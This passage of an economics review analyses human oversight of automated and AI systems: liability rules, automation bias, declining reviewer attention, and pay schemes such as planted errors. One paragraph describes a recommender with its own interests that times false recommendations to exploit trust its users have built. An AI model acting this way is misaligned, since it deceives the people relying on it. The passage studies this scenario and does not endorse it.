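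Liability also affects which price the manufacturer chooses. The manufacturer's liability lowers its profit from selling to everyone and leaves its profit from selling only to sophisticated users unchanged. Shifting liability to the user can therefore lead the manufacturer to cut its price (Proposition 3), whereas a more liable manufacturer may price out naive users or, if most users are naive, find the product unprofitable. Policymakers face a tradeoff between how good the machine is and how many people use it.

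These results depend on the safety condition. When more autonomy increases expected harm, as it does in the quadratic example for π below 0.61, a manufacturer that escapes liability invests too much in autonomy. Holding it liable would reduce that investment.

### The example worked through

Obidzinski and Oytana illustrate the trade-off with the same three machines, assuming that 25% of users are naive. The table shows the profits they report for a manufacturer that charges what a naive user will pay.

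| Autonomy | Price | Profit if the user pays for all harm | Profit if the manufacturer pays for all harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 16 | 11 | −1 |
| High | 32 | 7 | 1 |

Moving liability from the user to the manufacturer seems to make high autonomy the better choice, which is also better for society. However, a liable manufacturer could raise the price of the high-autonomy machine to 42, sell only to sophisticated users and earn 2 instead of 1.

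Two of the options give different results. If users pay for all harm, a sophisticated user will not pay 16 for the low-autonomy machine, because her total cost would be 52 with it and 50 without it. To sell to everyone, the manufacturer has to charge 14 and makes 9 instead of 11. That is more than 7, so it still chooses low autonomy.

The conclusion changes if the manufacturer can choose to sell only to sophisticated users. If it pays for all harm, it can charge them 26 for the low-autonomy machine and make 0.75 × (26 − 12) − 5 = 5.5, which is more than it can make from high autonomy at either price. Liability then gives it no reason to improve the machine and a strong reason to stop selling to naive users. The social cost rises from 41 to 44.5.

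The propositions don't depend on these numbers, but in the reworked example the choice of liability rule depends heavily on the share of naive users. If 60% of users were naive, excluding them would cost the manufacturer too much, so under full liability it would sell the high-autonomy machine to everyone, and the social cost would fall from 41 to 39. The switch happens at about 57%.

How much naive users would pay also depends on what they get wrong. In the model, for example, they overrate their own driving and so undervalue a car that drives for them. Another kind of naive user knows how often she goes wrong by hand but doesn't realise that automation will make her less attentive. If users pay for all harm, she would pay 40 for the high-autonomy machine, because she expects her harm per intervention to stay at 10. A sophisticated user would pay 36 and the model's naive user 32. At a price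 between 36 and 40, she would therefore buy the machine, while the sophisticated user, who understands the danger, would not. Obidzinski and Oytana say that their naive users may be too optimistic about the machine's autonomy, but users who overestimate its autonomy should also be willing to pay more for it.

They also assume the manufacturer has no competitors. With competition, they expect firms to offer naive users a cheaper product with too little autonomy and sophisticated users a more expensive one with the right amount.

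### Users who overestimate the machine's accuracy

Obidzinski and Oytana's 2025 model replaces inattention with automation bias, which they define as overestimating how often an AI's predictions are correct. The AI only gives advice, and a person makes every final decision. Harm comes from the AI's errors, which the 2024 model leaves out.

Suppose an AI predicts whether a patient has a disease, and a doctor works out whether this patient would benefit from treatment. Treating a healthy patient causes harm c. The doctor treats when the AI predicts disease, unless she finds that treatment would do no good even if the prediction were right. If a share v of patients with the disease would benefit, and e is the chance that her effort reveals whether this one would, the expected harm after a prediction of disease is

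p × [1 − (1 − v)e] × c,

where p is the AI's error rate. More effort reduces harm, but the reduction is proportional to p, so a doctor who believes that p is lower than it is will make too little effort. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time and she thinks it is 5%, she sees only half the benefit of trying. A doctor who rates a 95% accurate AI at 99% sees only a fifth of it. The same four-point mistake about a 75% accurate AI would hide only 16% of the benefit. Overconfidence is thus most harmful when the AI is very good.

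If users judge the AI's accuracy correctly, they should bear all the liability. They then make the right effort, and the manufacturer invests the right amount in accuracy because users will pay for it. If users overestimate the AI's accuracy, sharing liability with the manufacturer may help or do harm, depending largely on whether they also overestimate the value of an improvement. Under full user liability, the manufacturer makes the AI too accurate if users overestimate improvements, because it can charge more for them than they are worth; if users underestimate improvements, it makes the AI less accurate than it should be. Underestimation seems more likely for very accurate systems, because a user who already believes an AI is 99% accurate cannot raise her estimate much.

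The two models also differ on whether a manufacturer would want to correct its customers' mistakes. Obidzinski and Oytana suggested in 2024 that it might, because users who learn their own limits will pay more, but they argued in 2025 that a monopolist would not, because it would have to tell users that its product is worse than they think.

In an earlier version of this work, Obidzinski and Oytana (2022) found that a negligence rule generally leads to the best outcome where courts can use one. Under such a rule, the manufacturer pays only if its AI falls short of a required standard. By 2025 they were more doubtful, because courts may not know what accuracy to require or how much a manufacturer invested, and a minimum standard cannot stop a manufacturer from making its AI too accurate.

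The experiments on AI recommendations give the 2025 model mixed support. Fact-checkers did spend less time on a statement when the AI was confident. But the students in Skitka's experiment underestimated their aid's accuracy and still followed most of its wrong instructions, so automation bias does not require the belief that users hold in the model. In the model, the doctor also never puts effort into checking whether the AI's prediction is right, whereas most of the experiments measured that checking.

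### How well the attention model fits the experiments

In the 2024 model, the user always knows when she has to intervene, like a driver who has just received a takeover request. But the main evidence that people pay less attention to more reliable machines comes from silent failures, in which the machine gives no warning. As the Tempe crash illustrates, a single curve m(π) cannot describe responses to both takeover requests and silent failures. Attention may fall much less steeply for requests.

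DiMatteo, Berry and Czarnecki (2020) describe another crash in which the driver did not respond. In March 2019, a Tesla hit the side of a lorry's trailer ten seconds after its driver switched on Autopilot, and he did not try to avoid it. He had not been supervising long enough to tire. The model also does not account for users who don't know that they need to intervene.

We can add silent failures to the quadratic example by supposing that the machine wrongly treats a share p of the situations it handles as safe. If people deal with these no worse than with requests, expected harm is

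(1 − π + πp)H(m(π)).

When p is 1%, expected harm at π = 0.99 doubles from 0.0024 to 0.0048, which is almost the same as the expected harm without the machine. If people notice fewer silent failures than requests, as seems likely, the machine is more dangerous than manual control. More autonomy would help little, because at π = 1 all the remaining harm comes from silent failures.

The formula for the user's action may also understate the harm from inattention. A user with m = 0.9 always goes nine-tenths of the way from the default to the right action, but vigilance experiments suggest that people sometimes lapse completely. Someone who takes the right action 90% of the time and the default action 10% of the time has the same average response, but does ten times as much harm in the quadratic example (0.05 instead of 0.005), because harm grows with the square of the error. The noisy impressions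 in Gabaix's justification have the same effect. With either change, expected harm peaks at about twice the manual level when π = 0.42, and drops below the manual level once the machine handles 83% of situations. Intermediate autonomy still increases harm, but over a smaller range and by a smaller proportion.

The choice of default action also matters. Obidzinski and Oytana use the average right action as the default, but an inattentive driver is more likely to let the car continue as it was. Cars tend to alert the driver precisely when continuing would be a mistake. If the driver's default is two standard deviations from the average right action, harm per intervention is five times as high as when the two are the same. Gabaix notes that economists have no systematic theory of where defaults come from.

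Harm per intervention could also rise with autonomy while attention stays the same, because the user faces harder situations and lacks practice, as Bainbridge described. In the model, the whole increase comes from falling attention, so someone who fitted the model to accident data would overestimate the fall and might recommend alarms when the user needs training.

Finally, m depends only on π in these models. In the three-task gauge experiment, people did about equally badly when the automation's reliability stayed at either of two levels, and much better when it alternated between them. A curve that only falls with autonomy cannot fit that pattern. Workload and time on watch matter too, so the curve may be almost flat for a user with nothing else to do and steep for one with a phone in her hand. A falling curve could still be a fair summary for one product used in one way, but a court or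 regulator could not apply the curve for a car to a hospital.

Nobody has yet measured such a curve as the model defines it. *Using driver monitoring to estimate readiness in automation* (Gonçalves, Goodridge and colleagues, 2024) discusses the obstacles to a standard measure of a driver's readiness to take over. One approach, based on Gabaix's method, would be to randomly assign drivers to cars that ask for help every five minutes, every half-hour or once in several hours, and vary how far the driver has to swerve each time. If drivers in one group swerve an extra 60 centimetres for every extra metre they need, their m is 0.6. Repeating the test without the request would show how much lower m is when the car fails silently.

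## Models in which the user chooses how much attention to pay

In the baseline liability model, attention falls by assumption as autonomy rises. In other models, the user chooses how much attention to pay. Attention is tiring, and she gains less from it when the machine is better, which explains why she might check a good AI system less often. In many of these models she is right to do so, at least by her own reckoning.

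### A reviewer who earns more for correct work

Suppose an AI system drafts outputs and gets a share p of them wrong. A reviewer earns R for each output that is correct when it leaves her desk. She catches and corrects each error with probability e, which is her effort, and this costs her e²/2 per output, so each extra bit of care is more tiring than the last. Her expected gain per output is

R[1 − p(1 − e)] − e²/2.

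A small increase in effort adds pR per unit to her payoff and subtracts e per unit, so her best choice is e* = pR, up to a maximum of 1. Below that maximum, the final error rate is p(1 − pR). The table shows the results when R is 4.

| AI's error rate | Share of errors she catches | Final error rate | Her gain after effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 100% | 0% | 3.50 |
| 20% | 80% | 4% | 3.52 |
| 12.5% | 50% | 6.25% | 3.63 |
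| 5% | 20% | 4% | 3.82 |
| 1% | 4% | 0.96% | 3.96 |

Cutting the AI's error rate from 20% to 12.5% makes the finished work worse, because the user checks less and this outweighs the AI's improvement. The final error rate peaks when the AI's error rate, p, is 1/(2R), which is 12.5% here. Further improvement helps, but the AI's error rate has to fall below 5% before the finished work is better than it was at 20%.

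The reviewer gains from every improvement. If R reflects the full value of a correct output, her reduced effort isn't a problem, because the effort she saves is worth more than the extra errors. It is a problem when the errors harm someone else. Moving from 20% to 12.5% saves her 0.195 in effort per output and adds 2.25 errors per 100 outputs, so people are worse off overall if the harm from an error exceeds about 8.7, roughly twice what she earns by preventing it.

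### Dell'Acqua's formal model

Dell'Acqua derived a similar result in the model behind his experiment with recruiters. A candidate is either good or bad, and an AI gives each one a score s between 0 and 1. The density of scores is a·s^(a−1) for good candidates and a(1 − s)^(a−1) for bad ones, where a measures the AI's precision. When a is 1, the scores carry no information. As a grows, good candidates tend to score closer to 1 and bad ones closer to 0.

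A correct decision is worth 1 to the recruiter. After seeing the score, she believes the candidate is good with probability b. She can then check, which tells her for certain whether the candidate is good but reduces her payoff by C, where C is less than ½. If she decides without checking, she is right with probability b or 1 − b, whichever is larger. If she checks, she gets 1 − C. She therefore checks only when b lies between C and 1 − C. A more precise AI moves b towards 0 or 1, so she checks fewer candidates.

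The next table applies the model to a pool in which half the candidates are good and C is 0.2.

| Error rate of the AI alone | Share of candidates she checks | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 25% | 60% | 4.0% |
| 20% | 45% | 4.4% |
| 12.5% | 26% | 3.7% |
| 6.25% | 12% | 2.2% |

The user's accuracy is perfect with a useless AI, because she checks everyone, and with a flawless one. It is lower with an AI of intermediate quality (Dell'Acqua's Theorem 1).

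Both models need a careful check to be much more accurate than a poor AI, and to take little enough effort that the person checks nearly everything when the AI is poor. In the first model, if outputs are yes-or-no answers, p is at most 50%, and a better AI can make the finished work worse only if R is greater than 1. In Dell'Acqua's model, C has to be less than ½, and the share of good candidates has to lie between C and 1 − C, although he doesn't state this second condition in his proof. If only 10% of candidates were good and C were 0.2, a recruiter with a useless AI would reject everyone without reviewing them, so her accuracy would not start out perfect.

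The main difference is what the person knows. The reviewer knows only the AI's average error rate and checks every output equally hard, whereas the recruiter sees a score for each candidate and can save her effort for the doubtful ones, as the fact-checkers did.

The assumption that a check always reveals the truth doesn't fit Dell'Acqua's own experiment well. Recruiters working without an AI were right only 72% of the time. If that is near the best they could do, checking would rarely improve on an AI that is right 85% of the time, and a better AI should usually have led to better decisions. Dell'Acqua notes that with imperfect checking the curve would look more like a J than a U. The assumption also can't explain why recruiters did worse than the 85% accurate AI would have done alone, because nobody in the model overrides a correct recommendation by mistake.

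His Theorem 2, that recruiters who underrate an AI make more accurate decisions because they check more, depends on the same assumption. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that the assumption rules out people who overrule an AI that is better than they are. Recruiters who underrate the AI also check in cases where the check is worth less than the effort, C.

### How liability affects the choice

Obidzinski and Oytana extended their 2024 model by letting the user choose her attention, m, before she knows whether she will have to intervene. Attention costs her c(m), which rises faster and faster as m increases. She pays a share α of any harm and intervenes in a share 1 − π of situations, so she chooses m to minimise

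(1 − π)αH(m) + c(m),

where H(m) is again the average harm per intervention. At the best level, a little more attention saves her as much in damages as it costs:

−(1 − π)αH′(m) = c′(m).

H′(m) is negative because attention reduces harm, so the left-hand side is positive. Higher autonomy makes it smaller, and a larger share of liability makes it bigger. Differentiating the condition gives

∂m/∂π = αH′(m)/D and ∂m/∂α = −(1 − π)H′(m)/D,

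where D = (1 − π)αH″(m) + c″(m). D is positive at a minimum, so attention falls with autonomy and rises with the user's liability. What the baseline model assumed about autonomy is now a result. Obidzinski and Oytana write in a footnote that it holds only if the manufacturer bears some of the harm, but the formula gives the same sign when the user bears all of it. The effect disappears only when she bears none, because she then pays no attention at any level of autonomy.

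For example, let H(m) = ½(1 − m)² and c(m) = 0.05m². The user then chooses m = (1 − π)α/[(1 − π)α + 0.1]. The last two columns of the table assume that she bears all the harm.

| Autonomy (π) | m if she pays for all harm | m if she pays for half | Expected harm | Harm plus cost of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machine | 0.91 | – | 0.004 | 0.045 |
| 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.007 | 0.042 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.013 | 0.025 |
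| 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.004 | 0.005 |

Expected harm triples as autonomy rises to 90%, and returns to the manual level only at 99%. But the user's total cost keeps falling as autonomy rises, just as the reviewer's gain kept rising. A regulator who counted only accidents would therefore reject the 90% machine, even though a user who paid for every accident would still want it.

The table also contradicts a smaller claim in the extension, that extra liability raises attention less when autonomy is higher. Moving from half the liability to all of it raises m by 0.12 when autonomy is 50% and by 0.17 when it is 90%. In this example, the claim holds only at very high autonomy, so it needs a further condition.

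### Why the best liability rule changes

Making the manufacturer pay for harm could lead it to build a better machine in the baseline model, but in the extension the best rule is that the manufacturer pays nothing (Proposition 4).

As in the baseline model's high-price case, the manufacturer bears the full cost of harm under any rule, either in damages or through a lower price. The remaining problem is the user's attention. If she pays for only part of the harm, she chooses too little attention. The effect of her liability on the total social cost, SC, is

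dSC/dα = (∂m/∂α)(1 − π)(1 − α)H′(m).

This is negative while α is below 1, so the social cost falls as she pays for more of the harm and is lowest when she pays for all of it. With the 90% machine in the example, the social cost (harm plus attention) is 0.025 when she pays for all the harm, 0.028 when she pays for half and 0.050 when she pays for none.

Letting users choose their attention explains only part of why the rule reversed. Obidzinski and Oytana also removed naive users and set the cost of intervening, k, to zero. Manufacturer liability was useful in the baseline model because naive users would not pay extra for a safer machine. If all users are sophisticated, the baseline manufacturer builds the right machine under any liability rule. Removing naive users therefore turns manufacturer liability from potentially useful to irrelevant, and letting users choose their attention then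 makes it harmful.

Setting k to zero would have a similar effect even if the model included naive users. They value the machine only for the effort it saves them, so they would pay nothing if k were zero, and the manufacturer would sell only to sophisticated users. Without naive users, however, a positive k would not change Proposition 4, because the manufacturer can charge for the saved effort.

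Obidzinski and Oytana left out naive users because someone who believes she is already fully attentive has no reason to consider paying more attention. They expect a more mixed result in a model with both types of user. But they also describe naivety as excessive optimism about the machine's autonomy, and a user who is naive in that sense can still choose how much attention to pay. If she believes the 90% machine handles 99% of situations, she chooses m = 0.09 instead of 0.50, and expected harm more than triples. This happens even if she pays for all the harm, so raising her liability can't correct it. Making the manufacturer pay would at least give it a reason to tell her how autonomous the machine really is.

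The rule also works only if users have enough money to pay. Obidzinski and Oytana cite Hay and Spier (2005), who argue that the manufacturer should cover whatever consumers can't afford.

### When information is costly to process

The models so far specify the cost of attention directly. Rational inattention, an approach that the economist Christopher Sims introduced, derives it from how much a person learns. Even free information takes effort to process, so people choose how much to take in. Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean later studied how to infer this choice from people's decisions.

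The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy. For someone who believes that a statement is true with probability b, it is

−b ln b − (1 − b) ln(1 − b).

The person's uncertainty is 0.69 when b is 50%, 0.33 at 90% and 0.06 at 99%. The cost of attention is the reduction she expects in her uncertainty, multiplied by u, the cost per unit. Someone who is already nearly sure has little uncertainty to remove, so even a complete check has a low cost on average. In the reviewer's example, by contrast, the cost of catching half the errors is the same however rare errors are.

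Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2024), in *Human and Machine*, applied this approach to machine advice. A person chooses between two answers and gains 1 if she is right. They show in their proofs that she has a confidence threshold of 1/[1 + exp(−1/u)]. If she is already more confident than that, she answers without further thought. Otherwise she gathers information until she reaches the threshold. When u is 0.455, for example, the threshold is 90%, and she is right 90% of the time whether she started out 50% or 80% confident.

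Applying this threshold to the AI systems from the first example shows how much the effort of checking matters. Suppose the user starts out trusting each recommendation exactly as much as the AI's accuracy warrants.

| AI's error rate | Final error rate, reviewer with cost e²/2 | Final error rate, entropy cost and 90% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 10% |
| 12.5% | 6.25% | 10% |
| 5% | 4% | 5% |
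| 1% | 0.96% | 1% |

With the entropy cost, a more accurate AI never makes the result worse. The user stops checking altogether once the AI is more than 90% accurate, but by then its answers are already better than the minimum she would accept.

In *Human and Machine*, advice always improves overall accuracy, but it can increase one type of error and make people work harder. Suppose a disease affects 5% of patients, and a doctor examines each patient only until she is 90% sure of the diagnosis. Without a machine, she is already 95% sure that each patient is healthy, so she examines and treats nobody and misses every case. Now a machine correctly rules out the disease in 90% of patients, and half of the remaining 10% have it. She examines those patients until she is 90% sure. Her overall error rate falls from 5% to 1%, but half of her errors are now false positives, which she never made before.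 She also works harder, because the machine has shown her which patients are worth examining. Advice reduces effort when it settles the question without an examination.

### When more than two outcomes matter

The guarantee that advice improves accuracy doesn't extend to every decision. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, considered a broad family of costs that includes the entropy cost. They proved that advice never makes decisions worse on average when the world has only two possible states, such as ill and healthy, but it can when there are three.

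In their example, 10% of patients have a severe illness, 30% have a mild one, and treatment would harm the other 60%. Treatment is worth 3 to a severe patient, 1 to a mild one and −3 to the rest. With an entropy cost of 1 per unit, a doctor without an AI does enough testing to treat 86% of severe patients, 44% of mild ones and 1% of those whom treatment would harm. The average benefit is 0.36 per patient.

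Suppose an AI identifies every severe patient for her. Among the rest, two-thirds would be harmed by treatment, and finding the mild cases is no longer worth her effort. She treats all the severe patients and nobody else, and the average benefit falls to 0.30. She is better off, though, because the benefit minus her effort rises from 0.12 to 0.30. Chen and colleagues call this a shutdown because the advice stops a search that would have found something useful. They also show that an AI can draw attention away from the distinctions that matter most, and that making advice easier to interpret can lead to worse decisions.

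A better AI can do harm in both the first example and Dell'Acqua's model, even though each has only two states, because the cost of checking stays the same however unlikely an error is. Whether a fixed cost or the entropy cost is more realistic depends on the task. A fixed cost seems reasonable for reading a long program, which takes about as long whether 1% or 20% of programs have a defect. The entropy cost fits better when a person can stop as soon as the early signs are reassuring. A firm that wants to know whether a better AI could backfire should therefore find out how long a thorough check takes when errors are rare.

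People can make worse decisions without trying less. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026), people don't choose how much effort to make, but advice can still harm their decisions because they count the same evidence twice. Suppose a scan makes a disease three times as likely as not, and the AI's recommendation rests on the same scan. A doctor who treats the AI as an independent source thinks the odds are nine to one. If she treats patients when she is more than 80% sure, she will treat this one, because she is 90% sure when the evidence supports only 75%. Amin and colleagues find that a weak AI can make people's decisions worse when its information overlaps moderately with theirs. When the overlap is large, it is always better to let either the person or the AI decide alone.

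### Small differences in checking skill

All these models assume that the person works with the AI. In *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026), a worker can instead do the task by hand. If she delegates it to the AI, she decides how carefully to verify the result, and she redoes the task by hand if she finds an error. Workers differ in how quickly they do the task themselves and how well they find the AI's errors.

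In their main example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time by hand and the AI 65% of the time. She gains 8 from success and loses 6 from failure. If she puts effort s into verifying and her checking skill is q, she finds an AI error with probability 1 − 1/(1 + 2qs), at a cost of s. With f as that probability, delegation succeeds with probability

0.65 + 0.35 × f × 0.75.

The user's expected gain changes linearly with how often she delegates, so she should delegate either every task of this kind or none. A small difference in skill can change which is better.

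Consider workers for whom doing the task by hand costs 1.25. One with a checking skill of 0.24 does everything by hand and gets 75% right. One with a skill of 0.26 delegates to the AI, verifies with an effort of 0.57 and gets 71% right. The better checker is less accurate because she is just skilled enough to prefer delegating, which saves her some trouble. These workers need a skill of about 0.40 to succeed as often with the AI as by hand.

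A second threshold involves the cost of working by hand. Doing so raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points over delegating without checks, which is worth 1.4 to the worker. A poor checker will therefore work by hand if it costs her slightly less than 1.4, and delegate everything unchecked if it costs slightly more. That switch to delegating lowers her success rate from 75% to 65%.

A better AI can move more people past this threshold. If its success rate rises to 70%, poor checkers whose manual work costs between 0.7 and 1.4 also start to delegate. Their success rate falls from 75% to 70% because the AI replaces manual work that was more accurate, whereas in the first example a better AI made a reviewer check less.

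The sharp jumps come partly from assuming that all tasks are equally difficult. If difficulty varies, a small change in a worker's skill should alter her behavior on only some tasks, so her average success rate would change more gradually. Huang and colleagues report that the same broad regions of improvement and decline remain when difficulty varies.

They also fitted the model to data from one clinician in a chest X-ray dataset, as an illustration. This clinician agreed with experts on all 14 possible findings in 17 of 38 cases (44.7%) when working alone and 15 (39.5%) when working with an AI, while the AI alone agreed in 14 (36.8%). The estimate of checking skill therefore depends on the clinician getting one more case right with the AI than the AI did alone. The fitted model also implies that the clinician should have worked without the AI, although the study had already shown them the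 AI's output. The example shows how to connect the model to data, but it isn't evidence that people behave as the model predicts.

### Whether attention is under voluntary control

These models assume that people can pay more attention when they find it worthwhile. Some evidence supports this assumption. Fact-checkers spent less time on statements the AI was confident about, and greater motivation slowed the decline in performance in some vigilance studies. The operator in Tempe was streaming a television programme, which looks much more like a decision than a failure of concentration.

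Instructions to be careful have had little effect. Urging Mackworth's observers to be attentive didn't help, and neither did telling Skitka's students to verify the aid's output. These models predict this result even though they treat attention as voluntary, because an instruction that changes neither the reward for catching an error nor the perceived chance of one gives people no new reason to make an effort.

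People missed failures even when they were looking in the right place, as they did when researchers laid the gauges over the tracking display. This is better evidence against voluntary control. People seem to have considerable control over where they look and how long they spend, but less over what they notice.

A small change to the first example shows how the two combine. Suppose the reviewer catches errors with probability g × e, where e is her effort and g depends on fatigue, the display and other things she can't control. Her best choice of effort becomes gpR, and she catches a share g²pR of the errors. With R at 4 and p at 12.5%, she catches half of them when g is 1. When g is 0.5, she catches an eighth, and the final error rate rises from 6.25% to about 11%. She catches fewer errors both because her effort is less effective and because she therefore chooses to make less of it. A researcher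 who saw only the drop in effort might blame her motivation even if the display had caused it.

The distinction also matters for Proposition 4, because making users liable for all harm improves their attention only if they can adjust it. If m depends on autonomy alone, as in the baseline model, liability can affect who buys the machine and how good it is, but not how attentive its users are.

### Whether users know the error rate

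Most of these models also assume that users know how often the machine is wrong, but people misjudge this in both directions. The students in Skitka's study thought their aid was less accurate than it was, while most programmers who missed a silent defect were confident in their code.

In the worked example, a wrong belief about the AI's error rate can leave many more errors in the finished work, because the reviewer bases her effort on the rate she believes. Suppose she believes it is 5% and catches a fifth of the errors. If the AI starts to receive harder cases and its error rate rises to 20% without her knowledge, 16% of the finished outputs will be wrong, compared with 4% if she had known. Huang and colleagues extend their model to allow for such mistakes. In their example, a poor checker who thinks the AI succeeds 70% of the time, when it really succeeds 65% of the time, may give up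 manual work that succeeds 75% of the time.

Experience may not correct a reviewer's belief about the error rate, because she sees only the errors she catches. Suppose the true rate is 20% and she initially believes this, so she puts in enough effort to catch 80% of errors. If she takes the errors she caught as the total, she concludes that the rate is 16% and reduces her effort, so she now catches 64%. Next time she finds errors in only 12.8% of outputs and reduces her effort again. After ten such reductions, she catches about 9% of errors, and 18% of the finished outputs are wrong. A more sophisticated reviewer would allow for the errors she missed, but she would need to know what share of errors she catches.

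The context of a person's work can also prevent her from learning whether a machine makes better decisions than she does, according to ESMT Berlin's description of research by Francis de Véricourt and Huseyin Gurkan. A recruiter, for instance, usually doesn't find out how well the candidates she rejected would have done. Someone in this position may keep overriding the machine even if she has no particular mistrust of machines.

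The error rate may also depend on how much people check. In *Recommendations with Costly Verification* (2026), a recommender whose interests differ from its users' takes their checking into account when choosing what to recommend. It faces much the same problem as a monopolist setting a price. It gains from each false recommendation that users accept, but if it makes too many, fewer users will accept its advice without checking. A low error rate in the past is then a poor guide to its future error rate, since the recommender could exploit the trust it has earned.

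### Separating chosen from unchosen inattention

Dell'Acqua's experiment can't show whether recruiters chose to be inattentive, because he offered everyone the same bonus scheme. A recruiter who spent less time with the better AI may have judged that checking was not worth the effort, or her attention may have drifted because the AI seemed dependable.

An experiment could separate the two by changing one thing at a time while planting the same errors for everyone.

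| What the experimenter changes at random | If people choose their attention | If they can't control it |
|---|---|---|
| The reward for a correct result | They catch more errors when it is higher | They catch about the same share |
| The error rate people expect, with the real rate fixed | They catch more when they expect more errors | They catch about the same share |
| The reward, late in a long session | Detection recovers quickly | Detection stays low |

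The results would probably fall between the two columns, and the size of the effect would show how much of the inattention is chosen. In the worked example, doubling R doubles the share of errors the reviewer catches until she catches them all. A much smaller response would suggest that effort becomes tiring more quickly than the example assumes, or that something other than effort limits detection. Recording which files people open would help to tell these explanations apart. If a higher reward made people open more files but catch no more errors, that would suggest the second explanation.

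Testing the late reward also requires a comparison group that gets an equally noticeable message without any money, because the interruption alone might restore attention, as Mackworth's telephone call did. Researchers would also have to count false alarms, because a bonus for catching errors might only make people more willing to report errors.

Researchers could also ask what people would pay for help with their attention, such as a device that locks a driver's phone while the car is moving. A driver who knows that her attention wanders against her wishes might pay for one, but a driver who looks at her phone because she thinks it is worth the risk has no reason to. A driver who doesn't realize that her attention wanders would also refuse, so a refusal alone would not show that the inattention was chosen. Researchers could tell these two kinds of refusal apart by first asking drivers to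 predict how often they will look away, then comparing the predictions with recordings of their eyes.

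## Ways to raise a supervisor's attention

If people choose how carefully to check, an employer should be able to get them to check more carefully, such as by paying for correct work. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argued in 2025 that motivating reviewers this way gets harder as AI improves, a problem they called the human-AI contracting paradox. When errors are rare, careful checking hardly ever changes the result, so a reviewer who approves everything earns almost as much as one who reads every line.

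### Paying for correct work

A reviewer earns R for each correct output, and catching a share e of the AI's errors costs her e²/2 in effort per output. She therefore chooses e = pR, where p is the AI's error rate. To keep her catching half the errors, R has to be 0.5/p, which is 5 when the AI is wrong 10% of the time and 500 when it is wrong 0.1% of the time. In both cases her effort costs only 0.125 per output, and nearly all her pay is for outputs that the AI got right without her.

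Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, proved a more general version. If pay rises linearly with the number of correct outputs, and the worker cares only about average pay, the expected pay per task is at least C/p, where C depends on the effort the employer wants. Their second theorem covers any payment rule based on accuracy alone, such as a bonus for getting 99% of a batch right. For the same kind of worker, expected pay must be at least C log(1/p), which also grows without limit as p approaches zero, but much more slowly. When p falls from 10% to 0.1%, 1/p rises a hundredfold, while log(1/p) only triples.

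These results assume that pay cannot be negative. If the employer could fine the reviewer for each wrong output, a fine of 500 would give her the same incentive as a reward of 500, but she would pay it on only one output in 2,000. A base wage of 0.375 per output would cover her expected fines and her effort. But one fine would cancel her wages for more than 1,300 outputs, and few workers could or would accept that. Making users liable for accidents has the same weakness.

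The proof of the second theorem also requires one payment rule to work at every error rate. An employer who knows the error rate can do better by paying only for long runs of perfect work. Suppose p is 0.1% and the reviewer gets 824 if all of her next 1,000 outputs are correct. She now loses the whole bonus if she misses one error, so she again chooses to catch half the errors. She earns the bonus about 61% of the time, for an average of 0.50 per output.

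| Scheme that keeps e at 0.5 | Expected pay per output, p = 10% | Expected pay per output, p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for each correct output | 4.75 | 499.75 |
| Base wage with a fine for each wrong output | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Bonus for a perfect run (10 or 1,000 outputs) | 0.48 | 0.50 |

A perfect-run bonus also has problems. Checking whether any of the 1,000 outputs was wrong may mean reviewing them all again, and a reviewer who discovers an early mistake has no reason to keep trying. The paradox holds for ordinary piece rates, but the theorem does not show that every scheme based on accuracy must become unaffordable.

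According to Wharton's summary of Bastani and Cachon's research, a rational firm might delay better AI, accept occasional failures without any review, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. The summary also recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, which can greatly reduce what an employer pays for checking. If an AI is wrong in 1% of tasks and nobody can tell which, a piece rate that keeps e at 0.5 costs about 50 per task. If all the errors fall in a known tenth of the tasks, the employer needs to pay only for checking those, and the average cost across all tasks falls to about 0.48.

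In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon also suggests making inspection quicker or easier. In the example, halving the effort inspection takes halves the reward needed at any error rate, but the reward still rises tenfold each time errors become ten times rarer.

### Paying for planted errors

Yin and colleagues' own solution is to pay for correcting planted errors instead of natural ones. The employer secretly replaces the AI's output with a wrong one in a share ρ of tasks and pays a bonus b for each planted error the reviewer corrects. She can't tell which tasks these are, so she has to check them all. With the same cost of effort, she chooses effort e = ρb.

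If the employer plants errors in 5% of tasks and pays 10 for each one the supervisor catches, her effort e is 0.5. She earns the bonus on 2.5% of tasks, so the expected payment is 0.25 per task, no matter how rarely the AI itself is wrong. Planting errors in 0.5% of tasks with a bonus of 100 would produce the same effort for the same expected payment, and would waste less of her time on tasks whose answers the employer already knows.

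Under this scheme, the employer pays about 250 in bonuses per 1,000 tasks whether the AI is wrong often or rarely, so each real error costs more to catch when errors are rare. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, the reviewer catches about 48 real errors in 1,000 tasks, at a little over 5 each. If it is wrong 0.1% of the time, she catches about one real error in every 2,000 tasks, at more than 500 each. For many products, letting that error through would cost less, but planting errors makes sense where a rare failure does great harm.

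Yin and colleagues tested their method on survey and protein data, where it reached the same statistical precision as the alternatives for roughly 70–80% less money. However, the annotators were simulated and followed the effort formula. The method still did better than the others in one test where the simulated annotators responded only a quarter to three-quarters as strongly as the employer expected, which shows that the design tolerates some error in the formula. The tests do not show whether real reviewers would behave at all like this.

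Some evidence suggests that pay can change how people use AI. In an experiment with 180 people who made decisions with AI advice, a payment scheme designed to discourage overreliance significantly reduced it. However, the researchers warned that badly designed incentives could make decisions worse. For example, a bonus for rejecting bad advice could easily teach people to reject good advice too.

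### False bombs in airport scanners

Airports have planted errors for much longer than AI companies have. Their scanners add stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to the images of passengers' bags, a technique called threat image projection. A screener who suspects an item presses a button, and the machine immediately shows whether the item was one of these stored images. If so, she inspects the bag again without it; otherwise, someone searches the bag.

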